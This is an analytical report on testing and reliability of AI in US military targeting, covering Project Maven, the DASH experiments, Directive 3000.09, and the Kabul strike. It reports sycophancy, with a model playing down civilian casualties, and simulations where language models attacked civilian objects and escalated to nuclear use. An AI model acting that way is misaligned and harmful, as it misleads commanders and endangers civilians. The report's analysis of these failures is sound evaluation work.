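Models also usually choose words partly at random, so the same question may produce "probable command post" one time and "possible command post" the next. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a related fault, sycophancy, in which a model's answers match what users want to hear. For example, it might play down expected civilian casualties that would hinder the mission. They say that researchers have observed such faults in experiments and that the faults could plausibly affect military systems, but they give no error rates for targeting.

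A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is defensible. Suppose one informant reports a possible launcher in a barn, and two other agencies repeat the report. A summary that reads "three reports place a launcher in the barn" omits the word "possible" and makes one source look like three. If the three reports were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 27. Because two of them only repeat the first, the ratio is still 3. From a starting probability of 20%, the reader may think the chance of a launcher is 87% when it is 43%.

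Designers can prevent some of these errors by keeping dates, coordinates and probabilities in fixed fields that the model cannot rewrite, and by requiring a link from every claim to the original report. Software can confirm that the report exists and contains the quoted words, although a person may still have to judge whether it supports the claim. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. These records would help investigators only if they reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

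Asking the model the same question five times will expose some random errors, but not an error in the report the model uses each time.

### When safeguards fail together

Any combination of safeguards is less effective when they can fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, together they miss only 1%. If both rely on the same record, they may miss exactly the same errors, and together they still miss 10%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Between these extremes, the share of errors that both checks miss depends on how many of each check's failures come from the shared cause.

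| Share of failures from a common cause | Errors that two checks overlook | Errors that three checks overlook |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If half of the checks' failures have a common cause, adding a third check of the same kind provides almost no extra protection. Even if only 10% do, three checks are about ten times more likely to all fail than if they were independent.

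An error in a targeting database can easily get past several safeguards that rely on the same data, even when each works as designed. Suppose the database still lists a building as a military barracks, although it became a school two years ago. The no-strike list omits the school because its compilers used the same database. The casualty estimate assumes that no children are there because the software chose a population figure for barracks. A language model then summarises the file accurately, and an analyst confirms that the building on the screen matches the description, so neither catches the error.

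Category 3 of MIL-STD-882E requires protections to be independent. To establish that, engineers have to trace each one back to its data, including the images used to train the software, rather than just count them. Two recognition programs from different companies may still share a weakness if both were trained on MSTAR. The best additional check is often a less accurate one that uses different information. In the school example, a check that misses 30% of errors but uses last week's drone video would cut the combined figure from 10% to 3%, while rereading the database, however carefully, would leave it at 10%.

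People can also supply this different information. DeLuca and Vega describe teams that specialise in the civilian environment and work with "red teams", which challenge a plan from outside. One of their tasks is to reduce bias in positive identification. Such a team could notice that children walk to the barracks every morning, if it has its own sources and is shown the target before the attack.

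## How are the systems tested, and what can the tests prove?

Engineers can trace every safeguard back to its data and still not know how often the whole system will pick the wrong target. Finding out requires running the system and counting its mistakes, a process formally called test and evaluation. It works well for common errors but much less well for rare ones that kill many people, because a test programme may end before one occurs.

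### From stored images to real crews

To test a program that finds missile launchers in drone video, for example, testers start in the laboratory with labelled images that the program did not train on. A computer can score the program's answers on 100,000 images overnight, but the images show only the places, weather and vehicles that their collectors chose.

In simulation, testers can put a launcher under trees at dusk, park a school bus beside it and repeat the scene from every angle. Range trials then use real sensors and vehicles. Because each flight costs money, a trial may include only a few hundred passes over a few dozen vehicles. Everyone involved also knows that no families live near the range.

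In operational tests, ordinary crews use the system on realistic missions with realistic deadlines. This is the first stage that measures the combined errors of people and machine, which matter most for decision support. It usually also has the fewest trials.

The last stage is monitoring the system in use. If a program is normally wrong in 10% of cases, then about 10 in every 100 checked cases will be errors, give or take three, and a jump to 20 would be a clear warning. But if staff find out whether the program was right in only one case in 20, it takes 2,000 uses to collect 100 checked cases. Monitoring may also not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, of officials working on ten military AI projects. Officials on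 three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

The Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing "has become challenging for many AI components". One reason is that testers can't safely infer how a system will handle cases in between the ones they tried. If older software fires at anything faster than 300 metres a second, a tester can check 299 and 301 and be fairly sure about 250. But a network that recognises a launcher at noon and at four o'clock may still fail at two. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that statistical AI can give substantially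 different outputs after relatively small changes in its inputs, according to Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

### How many trials show that a rare error is rare?

Suppose testers show the program 300 harmless vehicles and it marks none of them as a launcher. If its true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

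(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

With a rate of 1%, this comes to 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For any reasonably large number of trials without a failure, a short formula gives nearly the same answer:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of trials

Showing that a system's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Twenty live missile firings would be an expensive test campaign, but even if none failed, they would show only that the failure rate is probably below 14%.

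The "95% confidence" describes the test, not the system. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most about one time in 20, so if a force tests 20 such systems, one may well pass. The test also can't be used to distinguish good systems from excellent ones, since a program that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure.

The number of trials grows quickly if anything goes wrong.

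| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |

Engineers normally fix any failure they find, so the earlier trials tested a different system from the repaired one. With ordinary software, they can sometimes argue that the fix affected only one function. Retraining a neural network may change its response to any input, so strictly, the number of trials has to be counted from zero again after retraining.

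To show that the program labels fewer than 1% of ambulances as launchers, testers need 300 ambulances, not 300 vehicles of any kind. If ambulances make up 1% of the vehicles on the road, testers must film about 30,000 vehicles to get that many, or seek out ambulances deliberately. A program that never marks anything will pass any test of false alarms, so testers must also count misses and cases where the program abstained.

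All these figures assume independent trials. Suppose the 300 images come from ten flights, with 30 images from each, and the results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5 because the light and the background hardly change. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 300 images then provide about as much information as 19 independent trials, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1% to nearly 15%.

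### Getting more out of each trial

Simulation can provide a large number of tests, since a million runs may take only a few days. If the program never failed in a million runs, its failure rate in the simulated world would be below three in a million. But suppose that nobody modelled smoke from burning tyres, that it appears in 1% of real missions, and that the program always fails in it. The real failure rate is then at least 1%, more than 3,000 times the simulated figure, and further runs would lower the simulated figure without changing the real rate. Range trials help here mainly as a check on the simulator, because testers can recreate the same scene in both and see whether the program makes the same mistakes.

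Stress tests can find failures in fewer trials than random testing because they concentrate on hard conditions. Suppose that rain at night accounts for 2% of missions and that the program fails in 20% of those. A test of 300 randomly chosen missions would have about a 30% chance of missing the problem, while 30 trials run entirely in night rain would have about a 0.1% chance.

The overall rate is the sum, over all conditions, of

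share of missions × failure rate in that condition

If the engineers fix the fault and then run 300 trials in night rain without a failure, failures in that condition add less than 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This is a much stronger result than 300 ordinary trials could give, but the other 98% of missions need their own tests. The calculation also depends on knowing how common each condition will be in a future war.

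In adversarial tests, people try to make the system fail. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how American engineers spent several days training a robot's detection system on Marines walking around, then asked eight Marines to approach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. A test using only people walking normally would not have revealed this weakness.

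An adversarial test can prove that a failure exists, but a test that finds none is much harder to interpret. The testers did not choose their tricks at random, so the result gives no failure rate. It shows only that the team did not find a failure with the time and imagination it had, and an enemy army may have years to look for one.

### What do American rules require?

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Developers must verify a weapon's hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. After a change to the system, they must test it again to make sure its safety features still work. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems under human supervision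 are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for enough testing to give confidence, and leaves programme managers and reviewers to decide how much that is. This makes some sense, because the tolerable rate is different for a weapon that attacks radars at sea than for one that attacks vehicles in a town. But two reviewers could both follow the policy and still reach opposite conclusions from the same 300 failure-free trials.

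In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a new version and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September. No new version had appeared by the end of the month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of Washington Post reporting.

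Sources disagree about whether the Pentagon had already loosened the policy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement. In September, though, Defense News still described that requirement as in force under the 2023 directive. No new version has appeared, so the formal rule seems unchanged, though officials may be applying it less strictly.

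A separate document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers testing with real crews. It assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect in December 2024, and the copy on the Pentagon's directives website lists no later change. In 2025 the Pentagon published two new guidebooks for engineers, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) in February and a companion on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) in September. Both cover the earlier tests, which developers run while they can still alter the design, and neither is binding in the way a directive is.

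Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision support, but the 2024 manual does, because it applies to AI-enabled systems in general. The White House's June memorandum also covers it, requiring all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable and robust, and calling for rigorous testing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing the gap in the directive by treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system. That would bring a platform like Maven under the directive. But Maven combines many programs that change at different times, and a rule written for missiles would require testers to decide which of those changes made it a new weapon.

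The White House defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. A laboratory score measures reliability. The memorandum requires both but gives no failure rate for either. It ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, which the White House must review before any publication, and plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

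The memorandum directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly, which leaves less time for 30,000 trials. But it also bars suppliers from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Although that clause has other purposes, it helps keep test results applicable, because results from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### Faster approvals for counter-drone weapons

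The clearest recent change to the approval process concerns weapons that shoot down drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026, and the Pentagon had issued a corrected copy by 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may no longer repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must accept existing test results from other parts of the department, and they will grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

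Under the cost-based threshold, commanders must also weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon, because a base without a working defence will miss every drone that attacks. Repeating an identical test at three headquarters adds little evidence anyway. The danger is that approvers may treat tests as identical when the conditions differ. A system that passed its tests in an empty desert will meet different objects at a base near an airport, even if its code is unchanged. The rule is sensible if approvers count the new surroundings as a material change. Otherwise, it applies a test result to conditions that the test never covered.

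The number of trials also matters for interim approval. Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, so they don't show that the risk is low.

### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*. Version 1.1, dated November 2024, sets "appropriate human oversight" as the standard for control, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The most important difference from the American directive is that the British rules apply to AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice. They also require teams to plan testing across a system's whole life. Each major defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for the policy, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

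In Britain, a targeting aid therefore isn't exempt from review just because it doesn't fire. But Britain doesn't prescribe a failure rate either, so under the wider scope reviewers have more systems to assess and no set number of trials without a failure to ask for.

International rules may require less. RTVI reports that the United States and Russia had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons in the last hours of a session that ended on 4 September 2026. They also had a requirement for a person to check targets selected by AI removed. The account comes from three unnamed people who knew about the closed talks, and neither government answered the Post's questions. The draft was advisory, but states were due to discuss in November whether to make it more formal.

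### What happened outside the laboratory

The best-known American example of a test result that didn't carry over to new conditions became public in December 2021, when Defense One quoted Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. He said an experimental program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. When the Air Force gave the program data from a different sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was correct about 25% of the time.

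In Simpson's account, the 90% was the program's confidence in its answers, though people often retell it as a claimed accuracy that turned out to be 25%. Overconfidence is arguably worse, because it can lead a commander to attack when he shouldn't. A commander who trusts a score of 90% should attack if a wrongful attack is less than nine times as bad as a miss. If the true probability is 25%, he should attack only if a wrongful attack is less than a third as bad as a miss. Simpson gave no sample size and the Air Force published no data, so the figure is an officer's recollection of one fairly old experiment.

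Later evidence supports this. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven's recognition software, used by the army's 18th Airborne Corps, identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, but less than 30% in snow. In Shaya's radar experiments, accuracy fell sharply in more cluttered scenes, which suggests that newer networks still have the problem. However, Rainey and colleagues found a much smaller drop in accuracy between simulated images and real ones from similar angles.

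The size of the drop evidently depends on how much the new conditions differ from the old ones. We can't estimate a typical drop from these cases, partly because the news covers dramatic failures rather than systems that perform as expected. Testers should vary the sensor, the angle, the ground and the weather separately before anyone relies on the score.

### Can language models follow the law of war?

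Testing a language model's targeting advice is harder than testing an image classifier, because there may be no agreed right answer to compare it with. Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) therefore had models run a simulated conflict and counted what they chose to attack. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 90 crisis simulations set in three regions. It measured attacks on civilian objects, attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses, and the average and highest number of simulated civilian casualties a model would accept.

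All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from about 17% to 67%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The test measures a model's choices, not whether it could tell a launcher from a lorry. The simulations also leave out people who would be present in a real headquarters, such as a military lawyer and a commander who can refuse. Thirty simulations per model are enough to show that an error is common. They would have been far too few to show that a model rarely commits breaches, because even 30 runs without one would leave a breach rate of up to 9.5% plausible.

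The rise over time is perhaps the most useful finding for testers. They would have missed it if they had only scored a model's answer to a single legal question. Given Chapa's point about small changes in inputs, they might find other problems by changing the order of the reports or the wording of the question.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports a related experiment in which newer models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. But deciding whether to escalate a war is a different task from deciding whether a building is a lawful target, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Neither experiment can show how well the versions that armed forces were using by late 2026 judge targets, because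 the targeting test would have to be run again on those versions.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the reliability of language models became the subject of a public quarrel between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. (The company also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which raises different questions.)

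Anthropic's argument was about engineering as much as ethics. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February statement that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule out such weapons permanently. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

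The Pentagon held that it must be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not decide which military operations go ahead. It also said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. Later in the year, a Pentagon official similarly said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, as quoted in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The same story reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 accepts that US forces "may" need completely autonomous systems in future. The two statements can both be true, because the official described present practice and the doctrine concerns future needs. But a supplier that signs a contract for any lawful use also agrees to lawful uses the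 Pentagon adopts later, which could include such systems.

On paper, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree less about reliability than their dispute suggests. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon shouldn't field a weapon that fails realistic tests, whether or not the supplier objects. Their dispute is over who decides when the evidence is good enough. The Pentagon can reasonably say that it knows the mission, runs the tests and answers to elected leaders. Anthropic can reasonably reply that it knows how its models fail, and that the policy offers little assurance because it sets no required failure rate and is due to be rewritten within months.

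Neither side's public statements included a failure rate for a particular weapon and task, so the claim that a model is "not reliable enough" is hard to test. A model might be good enough to guide a weapon against ships in an empty sea but far from good enough in a city. The burden of proof still seems to favour caution, because it takes thousands of clean trials to support a claim that a model is safe, compared with only a handful of failures to support a claim that it fails too often.

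The White House sided with the Pentagon on control in its June memorandum, which requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. An appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline published alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A ruling on procurement can't establish how often a model would attack the wrong target.

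### Who is left to run the tests?

The Pentagon needs enough staff to judge reliability for itself. The office that oversees operational testing, DOT&E, approves test plans for major programmes and reports independently to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

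The armed services carry out most operational tests themselves, so a smaller staff at DOT&E doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests. The cuts may well have removed some duplicated work. But the services want their own programmes to succeed, and DOT&E exists to check their conclusions. It now has 46 people to do that for aircraft, ships and missiles as well as AI.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which promotes its guidelines on responsible AI, had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, according to the GAO report described by KJZZ. The GAO added that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest and recommended that it address the shortage. The Pentagon agreed. Officials on the ten projects in the survey said they would benefit from better access to people who knew the guidelines, and four said that their project's requirements did not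 match the guidelines. Testers score a system against its requirements. If nobody has written down how often a program may mistake a bus for a launcher, a tester who finds that it does so once in 200 attempts has no standard for deciding whether it passes.

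## How do machines compare with people at the same task?

Even without a written standard, a tester can check whether a program does better than the people who did the job before it. A program that mistakes a bus for a launcher once in 200 attempts is an improvement if analysts do so once in 50. This comparison requires error rates for both the program and the analysts on the same task, and armed forces have published very few.

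### How often do people pick the wrong target?

Some of the best evidence on human error comes from CNA, an American research organisation that analysed civilian casualties for the US military during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's study of about 2,000 incidents in those wars and later conflicts. In about half of them, forces attacked civilians they had mistaken for the target, whereas the military in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. CNA's finding comes from case-by-case analysis, and it broadly fits the footnote in which the Joint Chiefs blamed misidentification for most collateral damage incidents.

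Some of these errors begin with how people look or behave. A helicopter crew avoided one such error after suspecting that two figures digging in a road were planting a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children. Other errors begin with a correct identification. A drone crew may follow the right vehicle, lose it in traffic and start following a different one, or pass on a location to a pilot who then sees something else there. A program that recognises vehicles might help a crew that has switched from a lorry to a car, but not one that has switched between two similar cars.

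"About half" is the share of civilian-harm incidents that involved misidentification, so it doesn't measure how often people choose the wrong target. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and 20 of them harm civilians. If half of those 20 were misidentifications, the rate of wrongful attacks is 1%. If 100 strikes harm civilians, the same share gives a rate of 5%. A rate calculated this way could also be too low, because the military's tracking of civilian harm was far from perfect, as Lewis and Ilachinski acknowledge.

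The human error rate also changes with training and orders. From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan used CNA's findings to change their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and continued to fall. Earlier, forces had stopped firing warning shots because a few had hit civilians, but soldiers then had fewer ways to warn approaching drivers, and total harm rose. A machine that outperforms people working under bad procedures may therefore do no better than the same people working under good ones, and improving the procedures may also be cheaper.

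### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans, and US forces were expecting another. The military first announced that it had hit a suicide bomber's vehicle, but the driver was an aid worker, Zemerai Ahmadi, and the missile struck him at his family's home.

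Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the Kabul drone strike, including 22 who were directly involved. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he found that a strike cell in Qatar had made a series of assumptions over eight hours. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of law. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. He thus attributed the error to people and their procedures. Lewis and Ilachinski discuss the strike as a case where AI might have helped, not one where it picked the target.

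Eight hours would be enough time for most of the decisions described so far. The problem was that further observation adds little if the observers fit whatever they see to what they already believe. Suppose a crew makes ten observations of a suspect's car and treats each as twice as likely if he is a bomber as if he is not. If the observations are independent, they raise the crew's estimate of the odds that he is a bomber 1,024-fold. But if an aid worker's ordinary day would produce the same ten observations just as often, they should not change the odds at all.

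Lewis and Ilachinski identify a procedural gap that encourages this mistake. Analysts counted visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against a driver, but had no matching process for visits that suggested he was a civilian. Ahmadi's car reportedly stopped at his aid organisation's office that day. With a list of such places, the strike cell might have counted that stop in his favour.

A second error came two minutes before launch. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that video from that moment showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said acknowledges that he had weeks to review data that the strike cell had to use within hours. He also knew that children had died in the strike, so he knew what to look for.

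Better object recognition could have helped with the second error but probably not with the first. A program could have correctly labelled Ahmadi's car "car", and the cell would still have believed he was a bomber. A program that scanned for people entering the area might have detected the child, as Lewis and Ilachinski suggest, but nobody has published a test of such a program on the Kabul video.

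Said called the Kabul strike "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions from it about other drone strikes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees and argues that it raises basic questions about the programme's methods. One strike can't establish an error rate, and few strike cells work during an evacuation, days after a bombing. But CNA had found misidentification in about half of the Afghan incidents it analysed, so this kind of mistake was not unusual. The Air Force classified the full report, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how typical the strike was.

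### Maven against human analysts

The best-known direct comparison comes from Bloomberg, which reported 60% accuracy for Maven's recognition software and 84% for human analysts. Military Times repeats the 84% figure. Bloomberg published its story in February 2024, so these figures were more than two and a half years old by late 2026.

The figures are also hard to interpret, because the published accounts differ on what the task was. Bloomberg's figures were for recognising tanks, while Military Times writes of objects in general. Either way, "correctly identifies" could mean the share of real tanks found, the share of marked objects that really are tanks, or the share of all objects labelled correctly. The first of these would count missed tanks but not other objects wrongly marked as tanks. A program that finds 60% of tanks but marks one lorry in 1,000 as a tank would be much less likely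 to cause a wrongful attack than an analyst who finds 84% but marks one lorry in 50.

The comparison also leaves out speed. If the program can search images containing 1,000 tanks in the time an analyst takes to search images containing 100, it will find 600 tanks while the analyst finds 84. A force that mainly fears missing an attack may therefore find the program more useful, even though it is less accurate. But searching faster also produces false alarms faster, and someone has to check them.

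Other published scores vary with the place and the task. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, after a week of combat trials in the Middle East, Maven's first product was about 80% accurate at recognising people, vehicles and types of building in drone video. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, says that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. The software also performed poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

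Each of these scores comes from a different task, so they don't show that the software got worse over the years. They also don't show how far it lags behind people in new places, because the published figures include no human score for the Philippines. An analyst who has spent years watching Afghan roads may also do worse in a jungle. But people sometimes notice when conditions have changed, an advantage that a single accuracy figure omits. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers who used Maven in exercises switched algorithms off when they saw the accuracy drop. In another case, they noticed that a change in the weather had made the software worse, and worked with its developers to improve it.

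The exercises began with fairly easy targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one from the summer of 2020, in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a target, soldiers confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank was easy to identify because it sat on an American base, did not move or hide, and did not look like a civilian car. Even so, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps' first experiment with Maven that August "did not go especially well".

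The 2024 figures seem to be the latest public comparison between Maven and analysts. The software has had time to improve since then, so 60% is a poor guide to its performance in 2026. But the lack of a newer figure isn't evidence that it has caught up with the analysts.

### DASH 2: choosing a weapon

The US Air Force has run more recent comparisons in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team spent two weeks building software to match weapons and aircraft to targets. Someone had already identified the targets, so the experiment did not test whether the software could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

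The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports the account of Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who took part in the tests. He said the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. Not all of the software's plans were viable. For example, it might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed this partly on the short development time and expected people to have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

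The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), sounds more positive. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people and generated 30 times as many options, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

Both accounts could be true if the human planners also made many mistakes, because software could then match them and still produce plans that would fail. But the official account doesn't include the human planners' score, so "on par" could mean that the software and the planners were both right 95% of the time or both right 60% of the time. The figures for quantity are harder to reconcile, since ten plans is only about three times as many as three. Perhaps the officials counted everything the software produced in an hour, while the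 general described a typical problem.

More options are useful only if someone can find the good ones. Two of the companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If a planner needs one minute to check each solution, checking all 300 takes five hours. If 30% are invalid, 90 would fail. With the ten plans in General Claude's example, the same planner would finish in just over ten minutes, still faster than the human team's 16 minutes. The machine's advantage therefore depends on how well it ranks its own plans, which neither account includes.

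### DASH 3: planning an operation

In September 2025, seven teams in DASH 3 built software to produce whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber along with its refuelling, surveillance and jamming. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, the machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

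The gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the plans were independent. The Air Force did not publish the number of plans, but if the two figures are simple shares rounded to the nearest whole percentage, the smallest samples that could produce them are 28 valid plans out of 29 for the machine and ten out of 21 for people. Even with samples that small, the machine's true rate could plausibly be only as low as 82% and the human rate only as high as 70%. However, the plans may not have been independent, because several plans from one crew may share the same mistake.

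The bigger problem is that the Air Force compared the best machine with typical people. Suppose seven tools each have a true success rate of 80% and each submit 30 plans. The best of them will score about 89% on average through luck alone. The Air Force could have compared the best machine with the best human crew, or the average machine with the average crew. Henley gives no scores for the other six tools, and some may have done worse than people.

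Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the experiment, volunteered several of its other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations best but also had to plan for other kinds of warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The Air Force also replaced the classified networks and data that participants normally use with unclassified approximations.

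The machines had never worked with those approximations before either, and both sides received the same 20 or so pages of documents. But the company with the winning tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People had to recall the right number from memory under pressure, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. Part of the 49-point gap may therefore exist because prepared data is easier to work from. That would still be an advantage in any war where somebody has time to prepare the data, but a human crew with a searchable database might have gained some of it too.

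The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and it is unclear from either account whether the evaluators knew which ones came from machines. Even to a fair judge, a complete, neatly formatted plan may look more valid than a hurried one. Ohlund also reported that his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs). That is encouraging, but the finding's reliability depends on how closely people could check thousands of outputs.

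In DASH 3, the organisers simulated weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. The software had handled weather badly in DASH 2, so DASH 3 doesn't show that the developers had fixed the problem. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. If each step went right 97% of the time and the errors were independent, the whole plan would be right 67% of the time.

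DASH 3 is good evidence that software can combine many known facts about fuel, range and timing faster than a tired crew can. Machines have long had this kind of advantage. We can learn little from the experiment about wrongful attacks, because a tactically perfect plan can still target the wrong building.

### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had over 2,000 people. Many regard the earlier cell as the most efficient in American military history. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat the claim, date the newer result to 2022 and refer to "20 do the work of 2,000" improvements in other kinds of planning.

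Probasco reports the claim that the corps matched an earlier targeting cell with 20 people, but gives no number of targets per hour, time per target or rate of misidentification. She based her study on interviews and on watching an exercise in June 2023, and says she left out details of the system because American forces still use it. She also says that the commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The claim therefore probably means that 20 people could process targets about as fast as the earlier cell, which is not evidence of how often either group chose the wrong target.

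The conditions also differed: the 2003 cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who was trying to hide, while the corps developed its methods through exercises that ran from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. The 20 people also had help from others who aren't included in that number. At least 21 software companies worked on the project, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. A full comparison of labour would also include the work of labelling images and writing software, even though it was done earlier and elsewhere.

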